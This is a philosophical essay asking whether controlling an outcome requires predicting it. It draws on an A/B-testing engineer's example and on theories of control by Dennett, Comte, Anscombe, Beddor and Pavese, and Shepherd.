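# Whether controlling an outcome requires being able to predict it

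## Control, prediction and the engineer who works by testing

Control is the power to bring an outcome into line with what one intends. Philosophers of action, control engineers and, more recently, writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what this power consists of, including whether it requires prediction. People often say that an outcome can't be controlled unless someone can predict it. Several philosophers hold instead that control is success one can reliably repeat, whether or not one foresees each step.

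An engineer works on a social media app whose home page, the feed, shows each user a stream of posts. A ranking algorithm scores every post and puts the highest scores at the top. The engineer changes how the algorithm computes the scores, for example by counting comments a little more and likes a little less. She has no idea whether this will make people use the app more, so she shows the new ranking to a random group of users for two weeks and leaves a second group on the old one. If the users with the new ranking open the app on more days, she gives it to everybody. If they don't, she discards it and tries something else. After a year of this, the number of days on which users open the app has risen considerably, though she could never have said in advance which changes would raise it. The two camps disagree about whether she controls that number.

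### How the test works

Engineers call her comparison an A/B test. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) describe the usual form in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments. Software assigns each user at random to one of two groups, and the user stays in that group on every visit. One group keeps the existing system and the other gets the changed one. (Statisticians call the first group "the control", a sense of the word unrelated to the power to control something.) The system logs what users do, and the engineers compute the same quantities for both groups from the log.

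An engineer's test is informative mainly because chance decides which users get the change. Microsoft found that users of Office 365, its subscription software, who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel. This was because heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay. An engineer who compares people who happen to use a new feature with people who don't can be misled in the same way. When chance alone decides who gets the change, the two groups otherwise differ only by accident, and those differences shrink as the groups grow, so a clear gap between them is very probably the effect of the change. The recommended minimum is thousands of users, because larger tests can detect smaller effects.

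The engineer's target metric is the quantity she tries to raise or lower, which in the example is the number of days on which a user opens the app. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call it the overall evaluation criterion and set two conditions on it that are hard to meet together. It has to be measurable within the length of the test, often a week or two, and the company has to believe that raising it causes the long-term results it wants. Profit fails the second condition, since a price increase raises profit this month but may drive customers away next year.

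The engineer uses feedback, adjusting what she does in response to the measured result. A thermostat does this when it measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on if the reading is too low. The philosopher Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, describes this kind, negative feedback, as an effect on the measured variable that moves it closer to a particular value, the set-point. The feed engineer's version is cruder. She has a direction but no set-point, and her measurement doesn't indicate what to try next, whereas a cold reading always calls for heat. She works by trial and error in the strict sense, making a change, measuring the result, and keeping or discarding the change accordingly. This process still has all the parts of a control loop that Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) list in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*: sensing (the log), decision-making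 (the rule for keeping a change) and intervention (the release to all users). None of these parts is a forecast of what the next change will do.

Unlike in the example, real teams build features because they believe in them, even though only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were designed to improve. But cases close to the example do occur. In 2012 an employee at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening the headlines of ads by adding the first line of the text below. The idea got a low priority and sat in a backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. A few hours into the A/B test, an alert went off because revenue was unusually high, which usually points to a bug such as double billing. There was no bug. The new headlines had raised revenue by 12 per cent, worth more than $100 million a year in the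 United States alone, and the result held up when Microsoft repeated the experiment. Kohavi, Tang and Xu add that nobody thought this suggestion, one of hundreds, would be the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.

### Three things the engineer might foresee

Engineers who work by testing might still foresee any of three separate things, which are easy to confuse.

A *forecast of the change* is a belief, held before trying a particular change, about what it will do. The feed engineer has no such forecast. After the test, she expects the gain she measured in the test group to carry over to everyone else, and she acts on that expectation when she releases the change. But she formed it by trying the change, so it could not have guided her choice of what to try.

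A *forecast of the procedure* is a belief that repeated trying, measuring and selecting will reach the goal, whichever changes turn out to work. The feed engineer may well have this forecast, perhaps because she has watched the method raise the metric for years and knows roughly how many attempts it takes to find a change worth keeping. Similarly, a casino owner can have a good idea of the year's takings without being able to predict the next spin of the wheel. But a new engineer who runs the tests by the manual, and has never asked herself whether the method works, could lack this forecast.

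A *forecast of side effects* is a belief about what else will follow from reaching the goal. For example, people might open the app on more days because the new ranking favours posts that make them angry, or because it keeps them up at night. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say an underrated merit of tests is that they reveal surprises in other metrics, such as slower pages, more crashes or clicks taken from other features. But a test can only reveal a surprise in something the company measures, and somebody has to choose what to measure. Bing judges its experiments on both revenue and user experience because the company already knew that a page plastered with ads hurts users. The headline test showed no harm on the measures of user experience, which Bing had in place because of that foresight.

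In practice, a person can have some of the three without the others. The Bing developer could trust the procedure because the system had a good record, yet nobody at the company had correctly forecast what the change would do. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a new drug may be confident that it will lower the patient's blood pressure but have little idea what else it will do.

Much of the dispute over whether control requires prediction depends on which forecast is meant. If control requires forecasting the effect of each change, the feed engineer controls nothing, because she never has that forecast. If it requires forecasting the result of her whole procedure, she may easily qualify. If it requires forecasting side effects, she might control the number of days on which people open the app but not what this does to them. Two people can agree on every fact about her and still disagree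 about whether she is in control, because one is thinking of her next change and the other of her whole year. Distinguishing the forecasts does not settle every case, since the recruit with the manual has none of the three, yet the recruit's metric goes up just as dependably as everyone else's.

### Dennett's definition and Comte's motto

The best-known definition of control that doesn't mention prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, he proposed that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. For example, a pilot controls a model aeroplane by radio if she can make it climb, dive or turn as she likes, within what such a plane can ordinarily do. The definition refers to what A wants and what A can make B do, but not to what A believes beforehand.

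Dennett's wording leaves open whether driving a thing into whichever state one wants requires some idea of which action leads to which state. One could object that nobody can do it without such an idea, and that may be true of aeroplanes. But this is a claim about what the ability takes in practice, and it needs its own argument.

Under this wording, the answer also depends on what B is. If B is the ranking algorithm, the feed engineer controls it completely, because she can set its weights to any values she likes. If B is the target metric, her control is less clear. She can apparently raise it, given time, but she cannot set it to a chosen value, such as exactly 4.3 days a week. Dennett's "whichever" suggests that control involves being able to choose among many states.

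On Dennett's account, a controller need not control everything that affects the outcome. Wheeler takes up this point in *Autonomy*, a chapter on self-governing machines, and illustrates it with a footballer who bends a free kick with the help of a wind he does not control. The footballer does anticipate the wind, however, so his control in this example relies partly on prediction. Wheeler also credits Dennett with observing that it can be rational to leave a decision to chance, as tennis players do when they flip a coin or a racquet to decide who serves. An A/B test is somewhat similar, because the engineer lets chance decide which users see which ranking so that she can learn what effect the ranking has.

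In a later lecture, Dennett (2019) argued that causation and control are different things, using remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. The contrast is presumably between a pilot, who can keep correcting the plane's course, and a gunner, who causes the shell to land where it does but cannot correct its path after firing. To hit a target, the gunner has to predict the shell's path before he fires. An engineer who released changes without measuring their effects would be in much the same position, and testing moves her somewhat closer to the pilot's.

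A definition from recent work on AI, like Dennett's, does not mention prediction. For Chin and colleagues, a person is in control if she can choose "plausibly attainable" goals that are not bound to come about anyway, and can then reach them reliably. They wanted a definition that covers a school teacher or a political party as well as a power station. The phrase "plausibly attainable" comes close to requiring prediction, but a person who sets attainable goals may have judged the odds or may just have sensible habits.

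*Physical limits of inference* (2007) defines two kinds of control mathematically. It treats a "device" as something with a setting, X, and a yes-or-no answer, Y, called its conclusion. The device *semi-controls* a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setting x guarantees that value (X = x ⇒ Γ = γ). This is very nearly Dennett's definition without the reference to wants. Full *control* adds a condition on the conclusion. For any question of the form "does Γ have the value γ?" and each of its two possible answers, some setting must make that answer true and make the device's conclusion agree with it. A device that only semi-controls Γ can therefore give it any of its possible values but may reach the wrong conclusion about which value it has. The added condition implies, among other things, that no device can control itself and that no two distinguishable devices can control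 each other. Neither definition fits the feed engineer well, because her settings don't guarantee a rise in the metric and at best make one likely. Still, the definitions show that being able to set a state is logically separate from having a correct view of it, and that one can define control with or without requiring a correct view.

The tradition on the other side is older. Its motto is that one knows in order to foresee and foresees in order to act, and it goes back to Auguste Comte (1798–1857), the founder of positivism, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte* ranks as the first philosopher of science in the modern sense. In the second lesson of his course of 1830, Comte, in *Cours de philosophie positive*, put it as "science, d'où prévoyance; prévoyance, d'où action": from science comes foresight, and from foresight action. His reasoning starts from human weakness.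 Our direct means of acting on the bodies around us are feeble and out of all proportion to our needs. When we do produce a large effect, he held, it is only because we know the laws of the phenomenon, and can therefore slip some small modifying element in among the circumstances that determine it. To know the laws is to be able to foresee, and nothing else lets us turn events to our advantage. That "nothing else" makes foresight a requirement for any large effect. (The motto can give the impression that Comte valued science for its uses. In the same passage he warned against exactly that, and gave science the higher purpose of satisfying the mind's need to know the laws of things.)

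Comte described engineers as a new class between the scientists and the directors of industry, who would take the sciences as they stood and deduce applications from them. The feed engineer doesn't do this, because she has no law of user behavior to start from. The Bing headline fits Comte's description of a small element with a very large effect, but nobody at Bing derived it from a known law. A follower of Comte could reply that the A/B test is itself applied science, since it rests on the mathematics of chance, and anyone who understands it can foresee that it will sort good changes from bad. On that reading, the motto requires predicting that the procedure will work, but not what each change will do.

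According to one of the two main positions, a person controls an outcome only if she has knowledge of the means, that is, only if she knows that a particular course of action makes success sufficiently likely. According to the other, she controls an outcome to the extent that she reliably succeeds at what she intends across suitably varied circumstances, and foresight counts only where it helps her succeed. Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, proposes measuring this kind of control by a success rate. An experienced feed engineer who trusts her method for good reasons may satisfy both positions. The recruit with the manual is the harder case, because she succeeds as often but could not say why she should expect to.

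## The view that control requires knowledge of what one is doing

Philosophers who think the recruit with the manual is missing something draw mostly on the study of intentional action, where the same question comes up on a smaller scale. Two people may knock a glass off a table with the same movement, one on purpose and the other by accident. According to a tradition with roots in Aristotle, they differ partly in what they know.

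### Anscombe on acting and knowing

The main modern source of this tradition is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*. She held that anyone who does something intentionally knows that they are doing it. It would be very odd, for example, for a man sawing a plank on purpose to say he had no idea he was sawing one.

Anscombe distinguished knowledge of what one is doing from prediction. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention, although the two sentences have the same grammar. The prediction needs evidence that the thing will happen, such as a wave of nausea. The statement about the walk needs no such evidence, because it is supported by a reason for going, such as wanting some air. So a person can have a view about what she will do next without inferring it from evidence.

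Anscombe calls what people know in this way about their own actions practical knowledge. An observer's knowledge has to fit what is already happening, whereas practical knowledge is, in her phrase, "the cause of what it understands". She imagined writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She would know what she was writing without looking, because she decides what to write. But if the chalk left no mark, it is hard to see how she could have known that she was writing those words.

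Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, discuss several responses to this difficulty, two of which disagree about how far ahead practical knowledge reaches. Michael Thompson takes it to concern only what is in progress. On his view, a woman building a shed knows that she is building one, even if a hydrogen bomb goes off before she finishes. Will Small thinks practical knowledge has to include eventual success, in the sense that the builder knows it will be no accident if the shed gets built. Anscombe's claim therefore involves a fairly strong prediction on Small's reading but none on Thompson's.

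### From control to knowledge

Anscombe claimed that anyone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing. In *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, Beddor and Pavese derive this claim from two premises about control. The first is that whenever someone does something intentionally, she is in control of doing it. The second is that someone is in control of doing a thing at a given time if and only if she knows at that time that she is doing it, and knows this through exercising her knowledge of how to do it.

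Their leading example comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who compared a clown who tumbles for an audience with a klutz who trips. Only the clown controls his tumbling. The klutz may well realise in mid-air that he is tumbling, but he knows it only by noticing what is happening to him, whereas the clown knows it because he is using his knowledge of how to tumble. This is why the theory needs both of its parts.

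The theory also handles cases in which people get what they intended in the wrong way. A philosopher at a conference plans to knock over his glass to distract his commentator. The plan upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks over the glass. He intended the result and his intention caused it, yet he had no control over it. He might even see it happening, but his knowledge of how to knock over a glass plays no part in the movement.

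A rival theory explains control by feedback, without mentioning knowledge. On this theory, people control what they are doing if they can adjust it so that it goes to plan, like a driver who steers back when the car drifts. Beddor and Pavese doubt that this is a different theory. They argue that nobody can adjust a course of action without successfully monitoring it, and that a natural way to understand successful monitoring is as knowing what one is doing, so the driver has to know that the car is drifting.

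The step from monitoring to knowledge is the weakest part of this reply. A thermostat monitors a room, but it knows nothing in any ordinary sense. Beddor and Pavese could answer that their theory is about people, who monitor things by forming beliefs about them. They consider whether justified true belief would be enough, but reject this using the case of an archer who shoots at a lifelike statue of a deer and hits a real deer behind it. But even if the driver needs knowledge, it is knowledge of how the car is moving now, so she can correct a drift that she did not predict.

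The theory requires the agent to know what she is doing, but not that she is doing it intentionally. Beddor and Pavese chose this weaker condition because of an argument by Juan Piñeros Glasscock. In his example, Sisyphus mops the floors of the Underworld from noon to midnight with water that gets slightly dirtier every moment. At noon he is cleaning the floors intentionally. Suppose this implies that he knows he is cleaning them intentionally. On a common view, knowledge requires a margin for error, so he can't know this unless it is still true a moment later. Then he is still cleaning intentionally a moment later, so he knows that too, and so on until midnight, when the water is much filthier than the floors and he obviously isn't cleaning anything. With the weaker condition, the argument stops after one step, because if Sisyphus knows at noon that he is cleaning, it follows that he is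 still cleaning a moment later, but not that he is doing so intentionally.

This solution implies that someone can lose control while continuing to succeed. At some point in the day, Beddor and Pavese say, Sisyphus is still cleaning the floors but no longer doing so intentionally, because he no longer knows that he is cleaning them. His mopping has not changed, and the floors are still getting cleaner. To someone who thinks control depends on what one can bring about, this looks like a mistake in the theory, but Beddor and Pavese think it follows from the nature of knowledge.

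### Knowledge of the means

The clown knows that he is tumbling while he tumbles, but many results come long after the action. Pavese and Beddor give a version of the theory that suits such cases better in *Skills as Knowledge*. They propose that a person controls an action if and only if her intentions and her knowledge of the means of fulfilling them together guide it. They leave aside whether she must also know that she is succeeding.

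The means need only make success sufficiently likely, and what counts as sufficient varies with the task. Someone who wants to boil an egg needs a method that nearly always works, while a fairly low probability of success may be enough for hitting a home run. The person also doesn't need a theory of probability or even the concept of a means, since a dog can know that it is likely to get a treat if it sits.

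Pavese and Beddor discuss a case from Katherine Hawley that bears on whether reliable success is enough for control. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping infuriates him. So she annoys him every time she tries. Pavese and Beddor judge that she does so neither skilfully nor intentionally, because she does not know the means by which she annoys him. A defender of reliable success might answer that Susie is less reliable than she looks, since she would fail if she smoked a cigarette from someone else's packet. Still, she always succeeds in her usual circumstances, and yet it is tempting to deny that she is in control.

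Pavese and Beddor use an example to argue that an agent needs knowledge, even though a true belief would lead her to the same action. Sam is locked in an escape room and can get out by entering a ten-digit code, which he is supposed to find by solving ten puzzles. He skips the puzzles and enters his favourite number, 1915114112, because he irrationally believes that it will work. By luck it is the code, and the door opens. Sam acted on a true belief about how to get out, but he did not enter the correct code intentionally, and he hardly controlled whether the door would open.

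Sam had no good reason for his belief, so perhaps a true belief held for good reasons is enough. In *Occupational Hazard*, another of their cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has good evidence that Jones got it, and resentfully decides to kill whoever got the job. He also has good evidence that Jones has a deadly peanut allergy and that he himself does not, so he shares a peanut butter smoothie with Jones. In fact Smith got the job, and Smith is the one with the allergy, which he recently developed without any sign. He dies, and so kills the person who got the job. His belief that sharing the smoothie was a means of killing that person was justified and true. But it was true only by luck, and he did not kill that person intentionally. Philosophers call such beliefs "Gettiered", after Edmund Gettier, who showed in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of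 knowledge.

Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, also offers a general argument, in case these verdicts depend on how contrived the stories are. An intentional action is under the agent's control, and an action that succeeds by too much luck is not. A success is too lucky if the agent would have failed in many of the similar situations in which she tried. People who act on knowledge fail in some similar situations, for instance because they get distracted or a gust of wind diverts the arrow. People who act on a luckily true belief fail in all of those situations and also in the ones where the belief is false. Pavese concludes that they fail in many similar situations, so their success is too lucky to be under their control.

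This argument shows at most that when an action rests on a belief about how to succeed, that belief must not be true by luck. It does not apply to trial and error in which a person has no such belief and simply tries something. On this argument, knowledge is also valuable because it makes success more reliable. Someone who thinks that control is reliable success could therefore accept the point about luckily true beliefs and still hold that knowledge matters to control only because people who have it tend to fail less often.

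Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson devised a case, which Yuri Cath later took up, in which whether a pilot is in control seems to depend on which situations count as similar. Bob learns to fly in a simulator under an impostor who tries to give him wrong advice but is so incompetent that all of it is right. Joe gets the same advice from a proper instructor. The two would land a real plane equally often. Cath thinks that Bob is in control of the plane, and Pavese thinks he is not, because Bob's belief about how to fly could easily have been false. If the similar situations include ones in which the impostor taught Bob something else, Bob often crashes. If they include only ones in which he flies with his actual training, he does as well as Joe. The second choice seems more natural for a passenger who is about to board, although Pavese could reply that the passenger cares about safety, not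 about who deserves the credit.

### The carbon copier and the athletes

The best-known counterexample to Anscombe's claim comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A man writes heavily on a page to make ten legible copies through layers of carbon paper. He neither knows nor confidently believes that the pressure is reaching the last sheet. Davidson held that if the man is in fact making ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

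One reply is to deny this. Thompson compares the copier to someone who buys a lottery ticket, and Small compares him to an untrained runner who attempts a four-minute mile. Beddor and Pavese mention a related answer, that a copier who isn't checking the copies lacks the kind of control that would make his success intentional. Thompson points out that he would normally look at the bottom sheet and write the text again if he had to. This reply is plausible for the copier, because few people have a firm view about how good he is at pressing through ten sheets, so it is easy to attribute his success to luck.

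Shepherd and Carter therefore replaced him with people who are plainly very good at what they do. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got a hit in 35.9 per cent of his official attempts, compared with a major-league average of 26.3 per cent. They think he got many of his 212 hits that season intentionally. But at no point in a typical swing did he know that he was getting a hit, since he failed nearly two times in three. Michael Jordan made about half of his potentially game-winning shots, and professional golfers sink about 30 per cent of their 12-foot putts. Shepherd and Carter also give an example from outside sport, a woman called Beth who tries to crack eggs without spilling any down the side of the bowl and often fails.

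The two philosophers applied the same objection to control itself a year later. Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, discuss the footballer Megan Rapinoe, who gets 48 per cent of her non-penalty shots on target, and the golfer Justin Rose, who sank 43 per cent of his putts from 10 to 15 feet, the best rate on the professional tour. If these two have no significant control over their shots, it seems that nobody does. Yet they miss more often than they succeed, and on practically any theory of knowledge, someone who misses that often does not know that a given shot will succeed, so control is compatible with more failure than knowledge is.

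This objection seems right about knowledge of success, and it is a serious problem for the theory that a person controls only what she knows she is doing. It does not depend on odd coincidences, as Davidson's might, because most difficult things that people do well are like putting. It does assume that control comes in degrees, so that a golfer partly controls a putt that goes in 43 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks control is all or nothing might say that Rose controls his stroke and only influences where the ball ends up.

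One way to keep a knowledge requirement without denying that the athletes are in control is to lower what they have to know about the outcome. Pavese thinks that Davidson's copier does know that he is sufficiently likely to make ten copies by pressing hard. She relies on Sarah Moss's theory that a degree of confidence, and not only a full belief, can be knowledge. This explains how even a batter who fails nineteen times out of twenty can hit the ball intentionally when he does hit it. But it fits badly with her own account of luck. The batter would have failed in most similar situations, so on that account his hit should count as too lucky to be under his control. She could allow more failures for harder tasks, but then a luckily true belief might not always add enough failures to rule out control.

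Shepherd and Carter argue against the appeal to probability with two imaginary basketball players. Ticha has a 50 per cent chance of making a certain shot but thinks it is closer to 25. Marcus makes about 35 per cent of his shots but believes every one will go in. Both, it seems, sometimes score intentionally despite their false beliefs about their chances. Pavese could reply that 25 per cent is already sufficient for a hard shot, so Ticha still correctly takes her chances to be good enough. Marcus is harder for Pavese to accommodate. He too is right that his chances are good enough, but he thinks so only because he is always certain of success, and that certainty doesn't give him knowledge that they are.

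### Whether the means are any safer

The other way to save the requirement is to require knowledge of the means instead of the outcome. Beddor and Pavese suggest that the copier may only need to know that he is doing something that is a possible means of making ten copies, as long as he knows this by exercising his knowledge of how to make them. Pavese's *Practical Knowledge First* (2022) develops this idea into a theory of intentional action, on which people act intentionally if they know that they are doing one thing in order to do another, and know this through knowing how to do the other. The copier knows that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies. Pujols may not know that he is hitting a home run, but he knows that he is swinging the bat in a certain way in order to hit the ball.

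Carter and Shepherd answer that the means can be as risky as the end. Rapinoe may take a free kick by putting a particular spin on the ball, and she may get the spin right only 65 per cent of the time. Then she does not know that she is putting that spin on the ball, even when she is. She may still know that she is doing something simpler, such as kicking the ball, but Carter and Shepherd see no reason why there must always be a simpler step that is free of risk, though they admit that kicking is not the most natural example. They also argue that someone who can raise her chances from 40 to 60 per cent by concentrating seems to have more control when she concentrates, whether or not she then knows that she is carrying out the means.

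Their answer shows that the theory can't take a safe first step for granted, though there probably is one in most ordinary cases. Rapinoe knows that she is running up to the ball, and the copier knows that he is holding a pen. But this kind of knowledge is easy to have. Sam, in the escape room, also knows that he is pressing buttons to open the door. Unlike Rapinoe, who knows how to score from a free kick, he doesn't know how to find the code. Know-how therefore explains most of the difference in control between them.

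Carter and Shepherd also object that the theory may be circular. It explains control by the exercise of know-how, and exercising know-how is, at least in part, carrying out an intention in the right way, which the philosopher with the shaking hand does not do. But the most natural account of "the right way" is "with control", which is what the theory was meant to explain. They consider ways to avoid the circle, including one based on Ernest Sosa's idea that a success can manifest a person's competence. That one does avoid it, but the defender must then say that people manifest competence only when they know they are succeeding, and the athletes are a counterexample to this as well.

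The most awkward case for the view that control requires knowledge of the means involves no belief, true or false, about whether the method will work. In one of Carter and Shepherd's examples, a skilled baseball player called Ichiro faces a pitcher who throws underarm, which he has never seen before. He has no idea whether his usual way of batting will work, but he uses it for want of anything better and hits the first ball. Because he had no belief about whether it would work, he couldn't have known beforehand that it was a means of hitting this pitcher. Carter and Shepherd think that he still had considerable control over making contact, and that the hit was no fluke. Pavese's argument about luck doesn't cover him either, since he wasn't acting on a luckily true belief. One could object that Ichiro knew how to do many relevant things, such as watching a ball in flight and timing a swing.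 Carter and Shepherd grant this, but reply that a theory on which control requires knowing how to do some things or other explains very little.

### Which forecast each version requires

Beddor and Pavese's original theory requires people to know what they are doing while they do it. The clown can know this without a forecast because he can feel himself tumble. The requirement is much more demanding when the result comes later. Suppose a gardener tries a new fertiliser to make her roses flower more. In the weeks before any flowers appear, she can know that she is improving them only if she already has good reason to expect the fertiliser to work. For delayed results, the theory comes close to requiring a forecast of the change, which the feed engineer never has.

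If control requires only knowledge of the means, it can be enough to predict that a procedure will work. A cook may not know which spice a sauce is missing but still know that she will get it right by adding a little at a time and tasting. For hard tasks, knowing that one has a modest chance of success might be enough, if a one-in-three chance counts as sufficiently likely for a batter. But the cook must know something of this kind about her procedure. Someone who adds and tastes only because the recipe told her to, with no view about whether it will work, does not meet the condition, even if the sauce turns out well.

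Pavese's later theory still requires a prediction about the procedure, because it requires know-how, which she takes to be a kind of knowledge of the means. It looks less demanding because a person can do one thing in order to achieve another without expecting to achieve it. Pavese thinks full control requires more. A student may know that she is filling in answers in order to take an exam, and still not be in control of the exam because she hasn't prepared. To be in control, the student must know, or be in a position to know, as she reaches each part of the task, that it is a means to getting on with the rest.

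None of these versions requires the agent to predict side effects. The agent has to know about the action only as he intends it, so the man with the saw has to know that he is cutting a plank but not that he is waking the neighbours. These theories also imply that if he has no idea he is waking them, he does not control whether they wake.

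## The view that control is reliable success

Rapinoe and Rose miss more often than they succeed, but they could do as well again in another stadium or on another green. Shepherd thinks control consists of this ability to repeat a success, whether or not the person knows she will succeed.

### Frankie's home run

Shepherd's example is a baseball batter called Frankie, who usually strikes out and has never hit a home run. At practice his coach puts the ball on a stand, and Frankie hits the stand more often than the ball. Then he sees a film that convinces him that he only has to believe in himself. At his next turn at bat, he shuts his eyes and swings hard, intending to hit a home run, and the ball lands just beyond the fence.

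Frankie had hardly any control over the home run, even though he intended to hit it, his intention caused the swing, and he correctly predicted his success. He made that prediction because he was convinced that believing in himself would be enough. If the ball had come in one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or if his muscles had been slightly more tired, he would almost certainly have missed. Frankie lacks what Shepherd calls flexible repeatability, the ability to carry out the same intention repeatedly as circumstances change.

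On Shepherd's measure, a person's degree of control is how often she reaches a given standard across a large and well-selected set of circumstances. In each of them she must have the same intention and try to carry it out. The circumstances are hypothetical, so she can have control the first time she tries something, as long as she would succeed often in similar cases. That would explain why Ichiro seems to control his first hit against an underarm pitcher.

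The standard can be lower than complete success. Suppose Bill, a darts player, aims at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye, 0.46 for coming within an inch, and 0.82 for coming within five. The throws and the intention are the same in each case, so whether Bill controls his darts depends on how close he has to get.

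On this view, how much control someone has also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each of Bill's throws has an independent 11% chance of hitting the bullseye, the chance that at least one of twenty hits is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 0.90. So he has little control over whether his next dart hits the bullseye, but a lot over whether he hits it at least once in an evening of twenty throws. The feed engineer may likewise have little control over whether her next change raises the metric, but much more over whether the metric rises in a year.

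### Plans without forecasts

In a later book, *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) applies the measure to plans in general. He borrows a model from the philosopher Myles Brand, in which a plan consists of types of behaviour, the order in which they depend on one another, and the results that count as goals. Two people can follow the same recipe and still have different plans, because one wants a good cake and the other wants to find out whether the recipe is any good, so if the cake is awful, only the first has failed.

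Plans can also branch, with different steps for different results, as in "Release the change if the metric rises, otherwise discard it and try another." The agent needs to represent a goal and a way of pursuing it, but she need not believe that the next step will work. The recruit with the manual therefore has as much control as an experienced colleague with the same success rate.

A person who has control does not exercise it in every success. The philosopher who wants to knock over his glass could easily do so on purpose, but he exercises no control when nerves make his hand shake and knock it over. Shepherd therefore adds two conditions for a particular success to be an exercise of control. It has to be within the agent's normal range in circumstances like hers, and it has to come about by a route that normally leads to such successes. A golfer who often hits the fairway exercises less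 control than usual when her ball gets there by bouncing off a tree.

Shepherd considers Dwight, a basketball player who makes half his free throws. Dwight makes one shot and misses the next, and the only difference between them is random noise. Shepherd says that Dwight exercised the same amount of control both times, so control over a single shot does not always depend on whether it succeeds.

### Who selects the circumstances

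The measure depends heavily on what counts as "well-selected". Shepherd says the set must be so large that adding more cases hardly changes the success rate, and that whoever selects it should say what stays the same, what varies and by how much. A set of just Frankie's home run and one miss gives a success rate of one half, from which we learn nothing useful about Frankie.

Beyond these rules, the choice of circumstances depends on what one wants to find out. A basketball player called Nic makes 91 per cent of his free throws but has recently missed the ones that would have won the game. Shepherd would measure Nic's control separately in "hot" circumstances, where fears or desires interfere with what he is trying to do, and in "cold" ones, where they do not. One can also vary the surroundings. An amateur darts player may do well only with his own darts in his own pub, while a professional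 does well in most places and with most darts.

So one person pursuing one goal may have success rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.26 in three different sets of circumstances. Shepherd refuses to combine these rates into a single basic level of control, because an average would hide why they differ. He compares a person's control to a histogram with many dimensions, and accepts that there is often no clear answer about which of two people has more control.

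Pavese points out that under Shepherd's definition, a person has control only if the set is well selected, so she would lose her control if a theorist chose the set badly. Pavese suggests saying instead that a person has a certain degree of control relative to a given well-selected set. This fixes the definition but leaves open which set to use when different sets give different answers, as they do for Bob, the pilot trained by an impostor.

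Control can depend on circumstances and still be a matter of fact. A car's fuel use per mile differs between town and motorway, and both figures are facts about the car. But the account cannot settle an argument between people who care about different circumstances. An engineer may have an excellent success rate while her users' habits stay roughly the same and a poor one if a rival app could appear at any time. Someone who says the engineer is in control has usually assumed one set of circumstances without saying so.

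Shepherd says that control is whatever combination of causal properties produces a person's success rate. The rate results from control, just as a thermometer reading results from heat in the body. In one person these properties may be mostly trained muscles, and in another mostly knowledge, so he can treat knowledge as one source of control without requiring it.

### Bishop, Valaris, Sosa and Kelley

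Other philosophers also explain control by what would happen in other circumstances, but they vary different features of the situation. In a 1989 book, John Bishop varied the person's intention. He held that a person exercises control only if her behaviour would have changed to match a different intention. A driver who controls her left turn, for example, would have turned right if she had intended to. The feed engineer could meet a version of this condition. If she intended people to open the app on fewer days, she could run the same tests and keep the changes that lowered the number. As with Dennett's definition, she would not meet it if she intended an exact value.

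Any strict version of the condition has trouble with precision. Erasmus Mayr discusses a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles per hour and does. He might have moved it at the same speed if he had been trying for 69 or 71, but he still moved it fast on purpose. Bishop requires a match only over a "sufficiently wide range" of intentions, which probably covers the pitcher but leaves open how wide the range must be. Shepherd's own counterexample is an agent who can carry out one plan in many different conditions but could not carry out even slightly different plans. This agent still seems able to control the execution of the one plan.

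Like Shepherd, Markos Valaris varies the circumstances, but he requires success in all the relevant cases, not just a high share of them. His view therefore depends heavily on which cases are relevant. A golfer who misses half her putts would control none of them, unless the misses happen in irrelevant cases. Shepherd's success rate avoids this problem because it allows for partial control.

Ernest Sosa requires the success to manifest the person's competence. This excludes an archer whose arrow is blown off course by one gust of wind and back by another, because the arrow hits thanks to the second gust, not her competence. Competence can consist of practised habits, so a person can meet this condition without predicting the outcome. But Sosa reserves a higher grade of performance for people guided by a sound judgement that they would succeed.

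In *A Control Theory of Action*, Mikayla Kelley treats the views of Bishop and Shepherd as descriptions of two kinds of control. She imagines two basketball players who each have considerable control of one kind but lack the other. One can make an ordinary free throw in heat or cold, indoors or outdoors, tired or fresh. The other can drop the ball straight through or bounce it off the backboard or the front of the rim, but only in very precise circumstances.

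Kelley thinks that an action is a movement that the mover controls, and she sets three conditions on control. The person must aim at what happens, that is, represent it as something to bring about. The success must not be a fluke, so it must survive at least some small changes in the circumstances or the aim. And the aim must help to explain why the success is not a fluke, in a way that makes the success attributable to the person. Without the third condition, someone who decided to digest her lunch as her stomach gurgled would count as controlling her digestion, even though it would have gone on anyway.

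The third condition gets more complicated when success depends on something outside the person. A patient decides to kick his leg, and a mind-reading doctor who wants to help him taps his knee with a hammer. The patient's aim explains why the leg kicks, and the doctor is skilful enough that it would have kicked in many other circumstances. Kelley says that the doctor controls the kick and the patient does not. But if the patient had known about the doctor and meant to kick by way of the tap, both would have controlled it. To control something through an outside mechanism, a person has to use that mechanism as a means.

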